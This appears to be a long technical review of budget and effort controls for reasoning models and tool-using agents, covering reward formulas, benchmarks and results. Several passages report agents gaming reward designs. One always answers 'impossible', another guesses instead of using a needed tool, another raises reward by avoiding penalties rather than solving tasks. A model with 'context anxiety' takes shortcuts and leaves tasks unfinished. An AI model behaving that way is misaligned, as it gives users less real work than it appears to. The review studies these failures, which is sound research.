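Developers now offer control over reasoning length as an "effort" setting. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, always reasons before answering. The company's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced that the model would use maximum effort by default, with low and high modes to follow. Study notes on the company's technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, describe how training combined the levels. Moonshot AI first used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, each for one combination of subject area and effort level. It then trained a single model to imitate them on text that the single model had generated itself. Each specialist could learn just one way of working, and the final model had to learn which specialist to follow.

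*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the length cost itself. A line at the start of the prompt states an effort level *b* from 1 to 100. During training, every response loses

min{C, k(b) × ℓ/L₀}, with k(b) = k₀ exp(−(b − b₀)/τ),

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L₀ a reference length, C the largest possible deduction and b₀ the lowest effort level in training. The price per token is k₀/L₀ at the lowest effort and falls as effort rises. If τ were 25, for example, going from effort 50 to 75 would cut the price to 37% of its previous value, and going to 100 would cut it to 14%. Training compares responses only with others to the same question at the same effort, so a long high-effort response never competes with a short low-effort one.

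The exponential has a justification. Suppose each further token raises the chance of success by a·exp(−ℓ/q), where *a* and *q* depend on the problem. The model should stop when this gain equals the penalty for one more token. Solving for ℓ gives a length that rises linearly with *b*, at q/τ tokens per unit of effort. Equal increases in *b* should then add roughly equal amounts of reasoning, and more on problems where the benefit of thinking fades slowly. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation. It also fails once a response reaches the maximum deduction C, because further tokens then add no penalty.

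This penalty applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, although Lee and colleagues' results suggest this is risky. DeepSeek subtracts the group's average reward but does not mention dividing by the spread of rewards, so a small penalty would stay small in a group where every answer is wrong. That may be why the penalty is safe here, although the two teams' models also differ enormously in size and training.

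Raising DeepSeek's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, and accuracy on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test for agents, from 66.0% to 74.2%. Output grew by about two and a half times. Settings from 60 to 80 gave most of the maximum setting's accuracy with less than half its tokens. DeepSeek trained at only a few effort levels, yet values in between produced intermediate lengths. Its public service offers low, high and max settings, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100.

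DeepSeek says that control learned on single responses carries over to agents working through many turns. But its training also applied the effort setting to agent tasks, so the result may not be due to transfer alone. In three different agent programs, raising the effort setting always increased token use, but accuracy sometimes levelled off or dipped as effort increased.

At a given effort setting, the model adjusts the length of its responses to the problem. At maximum effort, it averaged 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026 and 86,100 on the much harder MathArena Apex. But raising effort from 25 to 100 at least doubled response length on all eight tests, whether or not the extra reasoning helped. Accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% on Apex, but by only 1.3 percentage points on GPQA.

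## Whether agents know what they have left to spend

To plan under a cap, an agent needs to know its remaining budget and estimate how much more the task will take. With six tool calls left, it should continue if the task needs four more, and stop or submit a partial answer if the task needs ten.

Knowing both figures doesn't make an agent economical, because a reward based only on success doesn't penalise those six calls. An agent that knows neither figure can still use little of its budget by stopping early on every task, but it will then abandon tasks it could have finished.

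### Showing the agent its remaining budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and UC Santa Barbara, gave search agents separate caps on searches and page visits. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web browsing.

| Remaining budget shown | Cap per tool | Correct | Searches | Page visits | Cost per question |
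|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the cap from 30 to 100 barely changed how much the agent searched, because it usually stopped after settling on an answer or getting stuck. Accuracy still rose by two percentage points, probably because 9% of questions had hit the cap of 30. Accuracy was already 12.4% with a cap of 50, so raising it further helped very little.

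The researchers then added a budget tracker, a short note after each tool result with the number of searches and page visits the agent has used and has left. With the tracker and a cap of 10, the agent matched the accuracy it had reached earlier with a cap of 100, at 31% lower cost. With a cap of 100, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points for all three models on all three sets of questions.

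The effect was much larger in programming. With a cap of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 55.4% of 500 software issues with the tracker and 36.8% without it, using about 46 calls either way. An agent that knows it is near the cap can submit its fix before the software stops it, which may explain most of the difference.

The tracker's instructions also advise the agent to make three to five varied queries at once while at least 70% of the budget remains, and a single focused query once less than 30% is left. The study doesn't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of the budget count.

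There is also little evidence that these agents are frugal. Under the same cap of 10, the agent with the tracker made more calls and cost 31% more than the agent without it. A fuller system called BATS plans around the remaining budget and keeps starting new attempts until it runs out. With a cap of 100, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, but it averaged 87 searches and about $1.10 per question. That is nearly twice the plain agent's accuracy at eleven times the cost. These agents use their budgets better, but they treat them as allowances to spend.

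### When the agent has the wrong count

A model may also act on its own estimate of what remains. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first model it had seen show awareness of its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. As the model approached the limit, it summarised its progress and acted more decisively to finish. Cognition called this "context anxiety" and found that it could hurt performance, because the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished.

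In *The model that learned to worry*, fischerafael reports that a model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave oddly precise wrong figures. Cognition addressed this partly by enabling a larger context window of a million tokens. The evidence is one company's observation of one model, without a controlled comparison. Still, if a model takes shortcuts because it underestimates its remaining tokens, a developer who looks only at token use could easily mistake them for efficiency.

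Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that lets developers give Claude a token budget for a whole multi-turn task and shows Claude a running countdown. By mid-2026, the setting was in beta on four models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The budget covers thinking, tool calls, tool results and final output, so a long document returned by a tool counts towards it even though the model didn't write it. The separate effort setting applies to each step rather than to the whole task.

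The budget is only advisory. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, says in its documentation that it "does not enforce a hard cap", so developers who need one have to add it. Anthropic advises developers to run a sample of typical tasks without a budget and record the tokens used before setting one. The model can see from a countdown how much it has left, but it still has to estimate how much the task needs.

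### Estimating what the task still needs

BAGEN tests this estimate separately. Lin and colleagues recorded agents working without a budget limit, then replayed each recording to the same model one turn at a time. After every turn except the last, they asked the model whether the task could still succeed within a stated budget. If the model thought it could, it had to give a range for the remaining use, and otherwise answer "impossible". The prompt listed past use, so the model didn't have to keep count. Asking afterwards also kept the tokens used for estimating out of the task's total.

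The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The four environments were the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a search task called Search-R1, real software issues from SWE-bench, and the warehouse simulation with its limits on money, time and storage.

For runs that ended in success, each range [low, high] was compared with R, the amount the agent actually went on to use. A range that contains R scores

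max(0, 1 − (high − low)/R),

and anything else scores zero. Suppose 1,000 tokens remained. A range of 900 to 1,200 contains the true figure and is 300 wide, so it scores 0.7. A range of 700 to 950 misses and scores 0. So does a range of 500 to 1,500, which is correct but too wide to be much use. The rule becomes stricter as a run nears its end, since a range 300 tokens wide scores nothing when only 300 tokens remain.

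Most of the models' ranges missed the true figure. The best result was Gemini's in the warehouse, where 50.2% of its ranges contained it. On the software issues, the share that did ran from 6.5% to 44.3% across models. The misses were more often too low than too high for all twenty pairs of model and environment. Bai and colleagues found that models also underestimated their token use when asked to predict it before starting a task.

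Models that solved more tasks were not reliably better at estimating. On Search-R1, Opus solved the most tasks (75.8%), but only 23.1% of its ranges contained the true figure, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and estimation, but they describe estimation as the ranges in one place and as the judgement of whether the task is possible in another. Because the warehouse has no success rate, the correlation is based on at most fifteen pairs, and its true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to strong.

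The models also predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of their answers still rated success as possible after 60% of the budget had been used. The answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

### Stopping early, and training the estimate

Even late warnings can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

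These totals depend heavily on the warehouse, where the researchers made half the cases impossible by setting targets and limits that the recorded run didn't meet. Savings there ranged from 42% to 91%, compared with 7% to 51% on the software issues. On Search-R1, whose runs are short, three of the five models saved nothing. The warehouse also accounted for 545 of the 562 wrong "impossible" answers, so stopping early looks safer elsewhere, though it saves less.

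The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to make these estimates on Sokoban. Supervised training on 794 worked examples raised its accuracy at telling possible from impossible cases from 25.5% to about 90%. Half the test cases were impossible, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model initially scored well below that, so some of the improvement must have come from learning to answer in the required form.

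Precise ranges were harder to learn. In the most successful run, supervised training raised the share of ranges containing the true figure from 10.5% to 37.4%, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning also cut the typical error, measured from the middle of the range, from 54% to 28%. However, it made the ranges much worse from a different supervised starting point.

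Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. The reward probably encouraged this. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, while a range could earn up to 1.8, but only if it contained the true figure, which the untrained model's ranges seldom did. Always answering "impossible" earned 0.1 on average, about five times what the untrained model earned.

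The skill was also fairly specific to the task. Models trained on Sokoban and tested on Search-R1, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. The training improved the model's estimates of spending but did not reward spending less. Training the agent's policy to stay within a budget is a separate problem.

### Using a known budget, and noticing a new price

An agent can know exactly what it has left and still use it badly. In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave models a stream of 60 tasks of eight types and let them acquire only three tools, each of which handled all later tasks of one type. Three types were common and five were rare, but the models weren't told which. Acquiring a tool the first time a type appears risks wasting one of the three on a rare type. In simulations, waiting until a type appeared a second time earned 43.0 points per stream, compared with 34.6 for acquiring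 the tool at once.

The researchers presented the same streams in four ways, always showing the remaining budget. The table gives the share of tools that each model bought when a type first appeared.

| Model | Coloured balls | Maths problems, no code | Code required but not tested | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
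| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

The models mostly waited when the choice was about balls, but rarely when they had to write working scripts. Wang and Xu suspect that training on unrelated coding problems has taught models to focus on the current problem. The GPT models ran with reasoning turned off, so they might do better with it on.

Training another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the ball game with reinforcement learning cut its first-sight purchases from 74% to 6%. The improvement carried over to coins and arrows but disappeared when the items were maths problems.

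Wang and Xu also varied the price of a tool, testing only Haiku. In the ball game, raising the price from 0 to 24 points cut how often Haiku bought at first sight from 23% to 6%. When it had to write code, the rate stayed at 97% or more. At 24 points almost no tool is worth buying, yet Haiku lost an average of 39 points per stream with code and 33 with balls. With balls, it responded to the higher price by waiting longer, but it still bought far too much.

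Prices can also change partway through a task. In *CostBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked models to plan travel with tools that could be called one by one or in bundles, which might cost slightly more or less than their parts. GPT-5, the best of ten models, found the cheapest sequence on 95.5% of tasks with five steps, but on fewer than 75% with eight. When prices changed without notice in the hardest setting, it succeeded only 35% of the time. A plan that cost even slightly more than the cheapest counted as a failure.

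Banning a tool changed the cheapest plan more than a price change did, but it hurt performance less. The models received a message about the ban but had to notice the new prices themselves. An agent told its prices only at the start may therefore keep following a plan that is no longer the cheapest.

### Checking the projected cost before acting

Software can take over some of the forecasting. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this on 765 tasks with a budget of 50 units and tools priced between 5 and 50 units per call. Showing GPT-4.1 mini the prices and its spending so far raised its natural compliance with the budget from 34.5% to 67.2% of tasks, so it still overspent on almost a third.

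The planner INTENT checks each call before the agent makes it. It simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call worked, then divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success to allow for retries. Suppose the plan is a search that costs 5 and works half the time, followed by a data request that costs 20 and works 80% of the time. The projected cost is 5/0.5 + 20/0.8 = 35. With 30 units left in the budget, INTENT would block the search, even though the listed prices total only 25. The agent then receives the projected plan and its weak points, and can propose something cheaper. A risk setting lets the developer make the check stricter or looser.

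INTENT kept every run within budget, as would any system that blocks calls that would exceed the budget. Its success rates are better evidence that forecasting helps. GPT-4.1 mini solved 63.8% of tasks with INTENT, compared with 30.9% when it was only shown its costs and 53.0% with the best existing method that also enforced the budget. For GPT-5 nano, the corresponding figures were 76.0%, 48.5% and 57.7%.

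However, the 50-unit budget covered only tool fees, not tokens. With INTENT, both models used about three times as many tokens as they did when they were only shown their costs.

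## Rewards for spending well across many turns

An agent that works over many turns has to make one budget last through all of them. Suppose it has 20 steps to find and fix an error in a company's accounts. If it starts by opening six files, at one step each, it has 14 steps left and can't yet tell whether they will be enough.

The reward usually arrives only when the episode ends, so a success reinforces a pointless step as much as the useful ones. The waste is visible only by comparison with rollouts that skipped it, but two 20-step rollouts usually differ in many other ways too.

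### Charging for each tool call

The simplest charge subtracts a fixed amount for every call. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, instead multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls as calls rise. Their method, OTC (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), has two versions. One uses PPO, a training algorithm that doesn't compare several attempts at the same question. Its factor is

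cos(mπ/(2m + c)),

where m is the number of calls and c is the most calls allowed. With a limit of four, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.50 with four. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls it took. When the researchers added the factor to the reward instead of multiplying, the model earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Reasoning models fail in the same way when short wrong answers earn a bonus.

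The GRPO version compares m with n, the fewest calls that have produced a correct answer to the same question so far in training. The factor is sin(πm/(m + n)) if n is at least 1, and the cosine formula applies if n is 0. When n is 2, the factor for a correct answer is 1 with two calls, 0.87 with four and 0.71 with six. Questions that need several searches are therefore at no disadvantage.

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the PPO version of OTC cut Qwen2.5-7B's searches from 3.28 to 1.04 per question (68%), while accuracy went from 44.9% to 44.6%. This is the largest saving in the study's main tests, and the comparison model was using most of its four permitted calls. The GRPO comparison model made only 1.70 calls per question. The GRPO version of OTC cut that by 42%, and accuracy rose from 39.9% to 44.4%.

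With the PPO version, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5% as its calls fell from 1.74 to 1.01. OTC may also have cut searches too far on 2Wiki, whose questions require facts from several pages. The 7B model trained with the GRPO version made 0.94 searches per question there and answered 31.1% correctly, while the one trained with the PPO version made 1.87 and answered 36.3% correctly.

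### How a charge teaches an agent to avoid its tools

Suppose solving a task earns a reward of 1, and three searches raise the chance of solving it from 30% to 80%. The searches are worth making if the charge for each is less than 0.5/3, or about 0.17. At a charge of 0.15, searching earns 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 on average, which is more than the 0.30 from guessing. At 0.20, searching earns only 0.20, so the agent stops searching and its success rate falls from 80% to 30%.

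A charge that suits a trained agent can be too high for one early in training. If the model's first searches are so badly worded that three of them raise its chance of success only from 30% to 35%, even a charge of 0.05 per search deducts 0.15 in total, which outweighs the gain of 0.05. Training then discourages searching before the model has learned to search well.

Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Translate-R1*, measured this kind of avoidance. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions in 22 languages and gave it a translation tool it could call up to twice. The model already handled languages such as French and Japanese well, but it often couldn't understand questions in others, such as Hausa and Zulu. The table gives accuracy, followed by tool use as a share of the two calls allowed.

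| Training | Questions, well-known languages | Questions, little-known languages | Maths, little-known languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3%, 0.0% | 49.3%, 1.4% | 30.1%, 7.3% |
| Tool free of charge | 82.3%, 77.2% | 76.0%, 66.2% | 62.8%, 92.7% |
| Flat charge of 0.1 per call | 82.0%, 0.3% | 48.7%, 1.4% | 51.5%, 27.8% |
| OTC | 82.7%, 0.0% | 50.2%, 1.5% | 42.2%, 22.8% |
| Conditional charge | 80.7%, 19.7% | 74.5%, 47.5% | 61.2%, 55.6% |

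With the flat charge, the model almost never translated questions in little-known languages, and its accuracy was 27 percentage points below that of the model with free translation. The benefit of translating still exceeded the charge. The model with free translation made about 1.3 calls per question, for which the charges would have totalled 0.13, against a gain of about 0.27. An agent that maximised its expected reward would have translated, so training must have failed to find the best policy. Changing the size of the charge didn't help.

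Jayarao and colleagues attribute the collapse in tool use to lucky guesses. A model that can't read a question sometimes guesses the right answer without using the translation tool, and that guess scores higher than a correct answer that used the tool. Training then favours guessing. This can't be the whole explanation, because wrong guesses should discourage guessing more often than lucky ones encourage it. Normalisation may also contribute, because when every attempt in a group fails, it can turn even a tiny charge into strong pressure against using the tool. That would also explain why a smaller charge made no difference.

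### Charging only where the tool is unnecessary

Their conditional charge applies only when enough attempts in the group have answered correctly without the tool. Suppose eight attempts skip the tool on a question with four options. If the model is only guessing, at least one attempt will be right 90% of the time, but four or more will be right only 11% of the time. A model that can read the question and gets 85% of such questions right will almost always reach four. A threshold of four therefore usually avoids charging for translation when the model is guessing, but still charges for it when the model can answer alone.

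Across the whole test, the conditional charge kept nearly all the benefit that translation gave when it was free, at 66% of the cost. The flat charge did slightly better on well-known languages, where avoiding the tool is the right policy. The conditional charge also depends on some attempts skipping the tool, so a model that already translated everything would never trigger it.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, fill that gap by forcing some attempts to do without tools. In their method, EAPO, at least two of the 16 attempts at each question have no access to search or Python. The reward for each attempt is then multiplied by

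d + (1 − d) × exp(−β(c − c_min)).

Here d is the share of attempts that failed, c is the number of calls in this attempt, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the charge. Suppose β is 1 and a correct attempt makes two more calls than c_min. It keeps 24% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts succeeded, and 89% if just two did. The charge therefore mainly affects questions the model finds easy, and it is weak early in training, when most attempts fail.

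On four sets of search questions, Qwen2.5-7B made an average of 2.87 calls when trained with plain GRPO and 2.08 with EAPO, while its average score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, rose from 46.8 to 51.6. EAPO also gives extra weight to uncertain tokens in correct answers, so not all of the improvement comes from the charge. Without the charge, calls on HotpotQA, one of the four sets, rose from 1.99 to 3.49, and the score fell from 54.1 to 51.2.

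EAPO reduced tool calls much less on easy maths. On GSM8K's school-level word problems, the model still made 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 1.08 under plain GRPO. The original model solved 90.2% of the problems without tools, and EAPO reached only 92.0%. Zeng and colleagues' fixed charge removed most calls on the same test with no loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current tests concentrate on hard problems, and that measuring overuse properly requires problems ranging from easy to hard.

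*SAAS* (2026) bases its search penalty on whether a question needs a search, doesn't need one or is uncertain. If no search is needed, a correct answer loses reward for every search made. If the question does need searching, a correct answer loses reward only for searches beyond the fewest used in another correct attempt. There is no penalty on uncertain questions.

An even simpler method is to give the agent a free allowance. *RetroAgent* (2026), which trains a model to plan the synthesis of chemicals, deducts nothing from the reward for the first 20 calls to its chemistry model and 0.02 for each later call, up to a total of 0.3. A successful attempt with 30 calls therefore loses 0.2. An attempt with no valid tool calls scores −1.5, compared with −1 for an ordinary failure, to discourage the agent from abandoning its tools. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) also leaves the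 first rounds of a search free, then applies a charge that rises with each further round.

When agents search too little, a developer can reward them for searching more. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds 0.5% to the answer's reward for each tool call, up to 15%. A fully correct answer earns 0.9 without any calls and 1.035 with 30 or more. A wrong answer earns no bonus however many calls the agent makes, but an agent that has found the right answer still has an incentive to keep searching.

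### Charging only for bad calls

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes charges for faulty tool use. The developers trained separate specialists and merged them into one model with 375 billion parameters. Malformed calls, calls to tools that don't exist and repeated calls could all reduce a specialist's reward. The listed penalties are:

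| Specialist | Penalties | Attempts that they apply to |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | −0.3 and −0.05 | all |
| Tool use | −0.3 and −0.1 | correct only |
| Search | −0.3 and −0.1 | correct only |

These penalties don't apply to valid, new calls, so they don't push an agent away from tools it needs, but they also don't make it frugal. Over training, the share of the knowledge-work specialist's attempts with a malformed or invented call fell from 32.2% to 0.1%, with almost all of the drop in the first 30 steps. Its attempts took fewer turns (14.1 instead of 20.0) but grew from 27,100 tokens to 35,900.

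If penalties apply only to correct attempts, a failed attempt full of malformed calls scores the same as a careful failure. If they apply to all attempts, the agent learns to write valid calls even on tasks it can't yet solve, but it can also raise its score without solving more tasks. The knowledge-work specialist's reward after penalties rose by 21.3 percentage points, from 58.9% to 80.2%, while its reward before penalties rose by only 11.0 points, from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the gain in reward after penalties therefore came from avoiding penalties, which a developer would miss by plotting only the reward used in training.

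### Training one agent for many budgets

None of these charges trains an agent to work within a budget the user states. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares ten rewards designed for this purpose. The researchers, from Apple and the University of Oxford, trained the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model.

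Most of the work used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out everyday requests by writing Python code over several turns. The budget limited one of three resources: generated tokens (including reasoning), calls to the apps' functions, or steps, where each block of code is one step. In BabyAI, a grid world described in text, the agent had to complete missions, such as opening two doors, within a limited number of turns.

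For each combination of model, environment and resource, the researchers trained one agent on six budgets. In AppWorld, they based the budgets on how much an agent used after training on task success alone. The 9B model's step budgets ranged from 10, about the fewest steps that agent ever used, to 29, more than it needed nine times out of ten. Episodes could run to 40 steps, so the agent could exceed any of these budgets.

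The prompt gave the total budget and advice on saving the resource, such as putting several calls in one block to save steps. A message after every turn gave the remaining amount. In training, each attempt was scored by subtracting the average reward of eight attempts at the same task with the same budget from its own reward, without dividing by the spread of the rewards.

Let R be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let x be the amount used divided by the budget. The overrun o is x − 1 if the agent overspends and 0 otherwise, and σ is the S-shaped function from Arora and Zanette's length penalty. The table shows each reward and the score it gives to four episodes, two that use half the budget and two that use one and a half times the budget.

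| Reward | Formula | Success, half used | Failure, half used | Success, 50% over | Failure, 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trunc | R, with the episode stopped at the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 (stopped) | 0 (stopped) |
| Gate | R within budget, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R within budget, otherwise −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Mag | R − 0.5 × min(o, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
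| Exp-Mag | R × exp(−2o) | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2o) | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, x/2) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(x − 1)) | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
| Rate | R, minus Λ if over budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Dual | Linear-Mag, minus Λ if over budget | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Λ is a learned Lagrange multiplier that rises when more than 5% of attempts at a given budget exceed it. It starts at 0 and can reach 1 in Rate and 0.5 in Dual. The table uses these maximum values. Each budget has its own multiplier, so staying within generous budgets can't make up for exceeding tight ones.

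Several of the formulas adapt rewards from reasoning models. Linear-Mag is DAPO's ramp, shifted to start at the budget. Linear-Cost follows DeepSeek's effort penalty, and Gate-Neg comes from Kimi K3. Only Linear-Cost and Sigmoid give successful runs a higher reward for using less of the budget.

### Two measures of success

Lamb and colleagues report two results for each agent. Within-budget success is the share of episodes in which the agent solves the task without exceeding the budget. Natural compliance is the share of episodes that end within budget without any outside cut-off, whether or not the agent solves the task. An agent that gives up immediately in every episode has a natural compliance of 100% and a within-budget success of zero.

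Telling an untrained model its budget achieved little. Even with a generous budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9B model succeeded within budget only 37% of the time, and the 4B model 19%. Under token budgets, the 9B model stayed within budget in fewer than half of its episodes. Training on task success alone improved these results, but the agent used similar amounts whatever budget the prompt stated. The better budget-dependent rewards further raised both within-budget success and compliance with the budget.

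The researchers ranked the ten rewards by how far each fell below the highest within-budget success at each budget. The table averages these results over eight settings, which combine two model sizes with four kinds of budget. "Near best" means within two percentage points of the highest.

| Reward | Best | Near best | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 points |
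| Gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 points |
| Linear-Cost | 11.6% | 39.3% | 3.75 points |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 points |
| Sigmoid | 14.0% | 39.2% | 4.31 points |
| Exp-Mag | 7.8% | 22.9% | 4.32 points |
| Gate-Neg | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 points |
| Rate | 3.1% | 26.0% | 7.46 points |
| Trunc | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 points |
| Linear-Mag | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 points |

Linear-Mag probably came last because its penalty is too small. Going 10% over budget lowers the reward by 0.05 under Linear-Mag, about 0.10 under Sigmoid-Gate and 0.18 under Exp-Mag. Even at twice the budget, a success earns 0.5 under Linear-Mag, so an agent that can't finish within budget does better to carry on than to stop.

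Rate has the opposite weakness, because it charges an over-budget attempt the same amount however much it overspends. If all eight attempts in a group fail and overspend, they score the same and the agent learns nothing from them, whereas Dual still gives smaller overruns higher scores. But Gate also scores such attempts equally, and it came second, so this can't fully explain Rate's poor result. Rate's price also rises slowly, which may have contributed. For the 9B model, with half the attempts overspending, the price takes at least 37 of the 120 training updates to reach its ceiling, and until then overspending is penalised only lightly.

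Gate-Neg generally produced the highest natural compliance but solved fewer tasks within budget than Gate. Suppose an agent partway through a task has a 30% chance of solving it within budget, a 40% chance of overspending and a 30% chance of failing within budget. Under Gate, the expected reward for continuing is 0.3, against zero for giving up, so the agent should continue. Under Gate-Neg, the expected reward for continuing is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the agent should give up. Giving up keeps the agent within budget but loses the 30% chance of solving the task.

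When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg overspent, their overruns were fairly small, even though neither reward penalises larger overruns more heavily. Compliance was high, but no method complied perfectly in every setting, so a strict limit still needs software to enforce it.

### Why stopping at the budget taught less

Trunc and Gate both give 1 for success within the budget and 0 otherwise, but Trunc ends the episode at the limit, while Gate lets it continue for no reward. Gate nevertheless came within 3.3 percentage points of the best reward on average, compared with 7.6 for Trunc.

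Suppose the budget is 10 steps. Two of eight attempts succeed in nine steps, and the other six would run to step 25 if allowed. Under either reward, the successes get an advantage of +0.75 and the rest get −0.25. With Trunc, the negative advantage applies only to the first 10 steps, because the later steps never happen. With Gate, it also applies to the 15 steps after the limit, so training discourages those directly. An agent trained with Trunc also never sees a message saying that it has overspent, and gets no practice in stopping after overspending.

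It is less obvious why this should raise within-budget success, since that measure ignores everything after the limit. Perhaps discouraging late steps also discourages the slow behaviour that leads to them, because the same model produces both. But Trunc saves the computing time for the extra steps, and the comparison gave both methods the same number of updates, so it doesn't show which is better for the same computing time.

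### How far to trust the rankings

Most of these comparisons use a single training run for each reward and setting. For Sigmoid-Gate and Linear-Mag, the researchers repeated the training with two more random seeds, using the 9B model with step budgets in AppWorld. The Linear-Mag runs differed by about ten percentage points at intermediate budgets and the Sigmoid-Gate runs by a few. Sigmoid-Gate stayed ahead at tight and intermediate budgets, so the large gap between these two is probably real. The differences of less than one point among the top four could easily change with new runs.

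The researchers also didn't test the advice in the prompts separately from the rewards. All the agents received this advice, including the one trained on task success alone, so the advice alone can't explain that agent's weaker results. But the same rewards might achieve less without it.

The agents learned to adjust how much they used rather than always using less. Under step and token budgets, they generally used more when the task was harder or the stated allowance was larger. Under call budgets, they used more on harder tasks, but the allowance made little difference. The agents also adapted to budgets and tasks outside their training, and made more calls per step when steps were scarce. But within-budget success gives no credit for unused budget, so the rankings don't show which reward produces the most frugal agent.

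### Choosing a reward by purpose

- If each call has a steady price and overspending does no lasting harm, subtract that price from the reward. Compare the agent with one trained without a charge, on tasks that need the tool, in case it has learned to avoid it.
- If some tasks need the tool and others don't, use a conditional charge like those in *Translate-R1* or EAPO, and include some attempts without tools so that training can tell the tasks apart.
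- If most of the waste comes from malformed or repeated calls, charge only for those.
- If software will stop the agent at a stated budget, aim for within-budget success. Gate is a sensible first choice because it has nothing to tune and came close to the top. Dual and Sigmoid-Gate are worth trying next.
- If the agent has to stop by itself, Gate-Neg is the better choice, at the cost of some abandoned tasks.
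- If unused budget is worth money, try Linear-Cost or Sigmoid, and measure average use as well as success.

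## How to test whether an agent has learned frugality

Agents that had to finish app tasks in a limited number of steps learned to put more calls into each step. In experiments by Lamb and colleagues, agents trained with three of the better rewards averaged about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent trained on task success alone made about one call per step at every budget. Grouping calls reduces the number of steps but not the number of calls, so these results don't show whether the agents would also save calls, tokens or money.

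### Four accounts of what budget training teaches

Training may teach the agent a fixed habit of spending less, whatever price or budget the prompt states. This is probably the easiest thing to learn, because the agent doesn't have to read the price. If training uses only one price or one budget, an agent with this habit can earn as much reward as one with a more sophisticated policy. A fixed habit would also explain why responses in one LEASH run stayed short after the length penalty had faded almost to nothing.

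Under meter-bound compliance, the agent economises only on the resource its training meter counted. Its reward depends on no other resource, and tricks that save one resource, such as grouping calls, are often useless for another. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motivations training tends to favour, points out that developers may use only a handful of reward functions. An agent could then earn full reward with one narrow motivation for each function, so an agent trained on a single meter would need only one.

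Price response means the agent weighs any stated cost against the expected gain, including costs it was not trained on. The same essay gives the best argument for expecting it. Narrow rules do badly whenever training presents a new situation, so training strengthens more general rules that still work. An agent trained on many budgets has to read the number in its prompt, and a language model already has a concept of price, so learning to act on prices in general might be easier than learning a separate rule for each resource.

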